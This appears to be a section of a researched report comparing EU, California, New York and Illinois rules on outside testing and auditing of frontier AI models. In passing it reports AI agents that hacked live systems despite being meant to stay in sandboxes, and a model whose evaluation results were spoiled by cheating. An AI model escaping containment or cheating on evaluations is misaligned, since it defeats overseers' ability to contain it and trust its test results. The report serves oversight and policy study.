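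A footnote in OpenAI's framework covers models that the company has already judged to be below its "High" danger level. If OpenAI fine-tunes or compresses such a model, or uses it to train another, the new version will "ordinarily" need no additional safety measures unless OpenAI has reason to believe that its abilities have increased significantly. This saves effort on the many small variants that companies produce, most of which are probably no more dangerous than the original. But ordinary fine-tuning may be one reason the released GPT-4 did better on ARC Evals' tasks than the earlier version.

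## What laws and the EU code require: outside testers, audits and new tests

California can penalise a large AI developer that breaks its own published safety framework. New York will gain the same power on 1 January 2027, and Illinois a year later. Companies still decide what to promise in their frameworks, and none of the three states requires an outsider to test a model. The EU's code of practice does require outside testing, as well as a new assessment when added tools materially change the risk from a model, but no company has to sign it.

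### The AI Act and the code of practice

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk", roughly the risk that the most advanced models could cause serious, large-scale harm. As adopted in 2024, the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations carries this risk. The company must evaluate the model, attack it to find weaknesses and reduce the risks. The Act lets either the company's own staff or outsiders do the testing.

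The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out a detailed way to meet these duties. A company may choose another way, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains, and following the code is not conclusive evidence that a company has complied with the Act. The signatories include Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to AI for Less Suffering, a site that quotes the Commission's list. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the rules on testing.

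The Act's duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Enforcement starts a year later for models that were already on the market when the duties began, according to *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025).

### When a signatory needs outside evaluators

Before putting a model on the market, a signatory must identify the model's systemic risks, analyse them and decide whether they are acceptable. As part of this assessment, Appendix 3.5 of the code requires testing by external evaluators who do not depend on the company financially or operationally, in addition to testing by the company's own staff. The evaluators should get adequate time, which for most tests means at least 20 business days. Where appropriate, they should also get a version of the model with the fewest safeguards and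 access to the model's internal activity. Charnock and colleagues object that the code does not specify what "appropriate" access means in practice.

A signatory can go without outside evaluators in two situations. One is that it cannot find qualified evaluators despite an early search, for example a public call open for 20 business days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. The other is that the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, which requires that:

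- the company foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm in question
- the new model scores no higher on relevant quick benchmarks, apart from minor gains that add no material risk
- the company knows of no other difference, such as new tools or weaker safeguards, that could foreseeably increase the risk materially.

*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together. If the company shows that Opus is safe and gives Sonnet similar protections, it may not have to repeat all the work for Sonnet. This makes sense when the reference model is the more capable one. OpenAI did the reverse when it relied on the standard GPT-5.5's results for GPT-5.5 Pro. Under the code, Pro's higher biology scores would make it hard to claim this exception for biological risk.

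The exception also has a loophole. A model on the market before the code was published in July 2025 can serve as a reference without having gone through the code's full assessment, as long as the company has no reason to think the model's risks are unacceptable.

Outside testing is supposed to continue after release. Unless the same exception applies, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on sale, its reasoning and a version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories must publish their criteria for choosing evaluators, and they normally cannot delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. This gives evaluators more freedom than METR had with OpenAI in 2025.

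### When the code requires a new assessment

The code provides for light tests and full assessments. Each signatory sets trigger points for the light tests, which can depend on time, training compute, the computing power available to users, or new tools. Outsiders need not take part in the light tests.

A signatory must carry out a new full assessment if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" its case that the risk is acceptable. The code's examples include:

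- further training, additional tools or more test-time compute, if these materially change the model's abilities, tendencies or what it can act on
- a material change in how people use the model or build it into products
- a serious incident or near miss involving this model or a similar one
- better testing methods, or other evidence that the earlier assessment was inaccurate.

If the company itself makes the change, it must finish the assessment before customers get the new version. Appendix 3.5 covers every full assessment, so outside evaluators should take part again unless an exception applies. The company can reuse earlier results that are still appropriate. After adding a browser, for instance, it might keep the old biology results and repeat only the hacking tests.

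The company initially decides whether a change is material, which is also the weakness of OpenAI's policy. But the code makes that decision easier to check, because the company must list, in its report to the Commission's AI Office, the foreseeable conditions under which its argument would no longer hold. METR had named similar conditions for its conclusions about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

A signatory must also send the AI Office an updated report every six months for its most capable models on the market, based on a full assessment. It can skip the update if the model's abilities, tendencies and tools have not changed, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model is similarly safe or safer for every risk. Anthropic's policy, by contrast, allows a new report to be based on old tests.

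The public sees much less than the AI Office. Signatories only have to publish summaries of their reports, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. A company that used no outside evaluators must justify this to the AI Office, but the public may never learn of it.

### What the Commission can enforce

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations, request access to models and fine companies up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover, according to The Next Web. JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies* (2026) adds that officials can question staff and order changes. The Commission enforces the Act, not the code, so failing to use an outside evaluator is not an offence in itself. A signatory that didn't use one would still have to show that it had met the Act's duties another way.

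The AI Office has few people for this work. The Next Web reported that the enforcement unit had 36 staff, while Fortune (2026) reported that the office was adding 38. Before August, the Commission depended on companies' goodwill, much as UK AISI does. IAPP reported that the Commission had no access to Claude Mythos in the spring, when OpenAI offered access to one of its models, and that a Commission spokesperson said it would obtain Mythos "if needed" once its powers began.

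By 31 July, the Commission was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about their models' hacking incidents, according to Foo, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. By mid-October it had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both as soon as that month. There is no public record of a fine under these powers so far.

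### The dispute over research and internal testing

The investigations may depend on whether the Act covers internal tests. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on a model before it reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers argue this exemption covers tests like OpenAI's.

Their argument is strongest for the unreleased prototype in the Hugging Face incident and weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which some customers were already using. The exception for real-world testing might also apply because the agents attacked live systems, though OpenAI had meant to keep them in sandboxes.

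The code supports a broader reading. Signatories agree to assess risks throughout a model's life, including during development before it goes on sale. They also agree to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved. But a voluntary code cannot extend the Act, so a signatory could accept these commitments and still dispute a fine. If the lawyers are right, the Commission's powers would not cover some of the most dangerous testing, in which companies run unreleased models with their safeguards off.

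### Three American state laws

California, New York and Illinois use nearly the same definitions. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including the developer's later fine-tuning but not the computing used to run the finished model. Most of the duties below apply to "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

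| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since 1 January 2026 | Signed, takes effect 1 January 2027 | Signed, takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Published safety framework | Required now | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 |
| Report when releasing a new or substantially modified model | Required now | From 1 January 2027 | Apparently from 1 January 2027 |
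| Outside test of a model | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Outside audit of the company | Not required | Not required | Every year from 1 January 2028 |

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) requires a large developer to describe in its framework how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that one incident involving a model will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The developer must also publish a report by the time it releases a new or "substantially modified" frontier model. The report, which can be a system card, must include summaries of the company's risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part, so a company that used no outside evaluators could comply by saying so.

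The law leaves each company to explain in its framework how it decides that a model is substantially modified. In an analysis, the California State Assembly described the bill as a "very light-touch approach", much narrower than SB 1047, an earlier bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a note by the law firm Wiley. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that the amendment added the report at release and copied much of California's wording. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also lets a state office write implementing rules and consider further reporting requirements. The office could perhaps use this power to define a substantial modification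 more tightly.

All three laws cover internal use to some extent. Large developers must send the state, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. A confidential summary could therefore cover a research prototype for which the company would never have to publish a release report.

### The annual audit in Illinois

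Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in early July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. Cooley (2026) sees the law as a move from requiring companies to document their safety processes to requiring them to show that those processes work.

The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law, including the duty to follow its own framework. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other. The company can pay for the audit, but the payment cannot depend on the result. The auditor gets unredacted documents and any other materials reasonably necessary for the work. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within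 30 days of receiving it.

This kind of audit checks different things from a model test. An auditor might find that a company followed its framework perfectly even though its newest model could break into well-defended networks. UK AISI could measure that ability on a cyber range, but that test would not show whether the company's staff respond properly to security alerts. An auditor with access to internal records could have found that OpenAI's staff failed to do so in June 2026.

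Brundage and colleagues favour audits of whole companies because danger also comes from how a company uses and secures its models. They propose four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice. The second relies less on the company's own statements, and they recommend it for the leading developers in the near term. Auditors cannot yet provide the top two levels, and the highest would rule out significant deception by the company. Illinois does not use these levels, so two audits could both find "substantial" compliance but differ greatly in depth.

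The companies also release models more often than the yearly audits take place. OpenAI released GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra between April and November 2026. An auditor could later review how the company handled all four, but the law does not require a new audit when a model changes.

### Larch under each rule

Larch, the imaginary chat assistant from the comparison of company policies, gets a browser and a terminal in April and more training in July. In this example, Larch exceeds the training thresholds, its developer has signed the EU code and earns more than $500 million a year, and every state duty has taken effect.

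| Event | EU code | California and New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| January: first release | Full assessment with outside evaluators, unless an exception applies | Published report, no outside test required | Same report, and an audit of the company at some point in the year |
| April: browser and terminal | New full assessment before customers get the tools, if they materially undermine the January case | New report only if the developer counts Larch as substantially modified | Same, though the auditor can check how the developer decided |
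| July: further training | New full assessment before release, on the same condition; a six-month update may also be due | New report if Larch is substantially modified | Same as in April |

The rules differ most in April. Larch's weights have not changed, so its developer could argue that there is no modified model to report under the state laws. Under the EU code, additional tools can be a reason for a new assessment, and the developer may not release them first and test later. Much of that work might already be done, because the code requires testers to use the tools that the developer is planning or considering. Larch should therefore have had a browser in the January tests if the developer was already planning to add one.

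Like the companies' own policies, the code might not lead to a test for prompt injection. Prompt injection is not among the four risks that every signatory must assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. An attack on a single user would also be far too small to count as a catastrophic risk under the state laws.

### Bills in Congress

No federal law requires outside testing before release, and the review under Executive Order 14409 is voluntary. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, that would set up a testing programme at the Department of Energy and bar developers from deploying the most advanced systems unless they took part.

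Anthropic has circulated a confidential draft proposal, which Politico published on 16 October 2026. Under the draft, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. According to The Next Web, safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

A court would provide the independent check that the government's handling of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 lacked in June. But the "imminent" standard would be hard to meet with a test result. A cyber range test can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but the government would still have to prove that someone was about to use the model to cause a catastrophe.

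The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic called this wording "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it. Illinois already lets developers comply through an equivalent federal law, but only if that law requires comparable independent audits. Neither bill appears to have become law by early December 2026.

### Arguments over mandatory testing

Competition is one argument for a legal duty. Anthropic loosened its policy partly because it feared less careful rivals, and a rule binding every large developer would weaken that reason. Outside testers can also easily lose voluntary access, as UK AISI found in September 2026.

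Brundage and colleagues write that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food. They do not think publishing more information would solve this by itself, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. Their criticism is a fair one to make of the California and New York laws, under which readers learn what a company reports about its own tests.

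However, the tests may not be reliable enough to base a law on. For example, METR could not get a reliable time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol because of cheating, so a law that set a fixed pass mark on that measure would have been hard to apply. The code lets each company define acceptable risk instead of setting a fixed mark, but this gives the company much of the control that a mandatory test is meant to take away.

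According to the news aggregator Particle News, trade groups objected to the Illinois bill over liability, unclear standards and its effects on open-source work, while OpenAI and Anthropic supported it. Levi and colleagues describe such laws as a state-by-state patchwork. The differences are still small because the three states' laws share most of their wording, but they could grow as regulators add rules.

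Qualified testers are also scarce, and the code excuses companies that cannot find any. This shortage is a good reason to limit mandatory tests to the most capable models and the riskiest changes, but a weaker reason to require no tests, because steady demand would encourage testing organisations to train more people.

Brundage and colleagues warn that audits could become a "checkbox exercise". They propose reviews after major releases and incidents, a body to oversee the auditors, and findings that expire automatically once their main assumptions no longer hold. The Illinois law has no expiry rule, so a favourable audit from early 2028 could remain a company's latest until 2029, however many models the company released in between.
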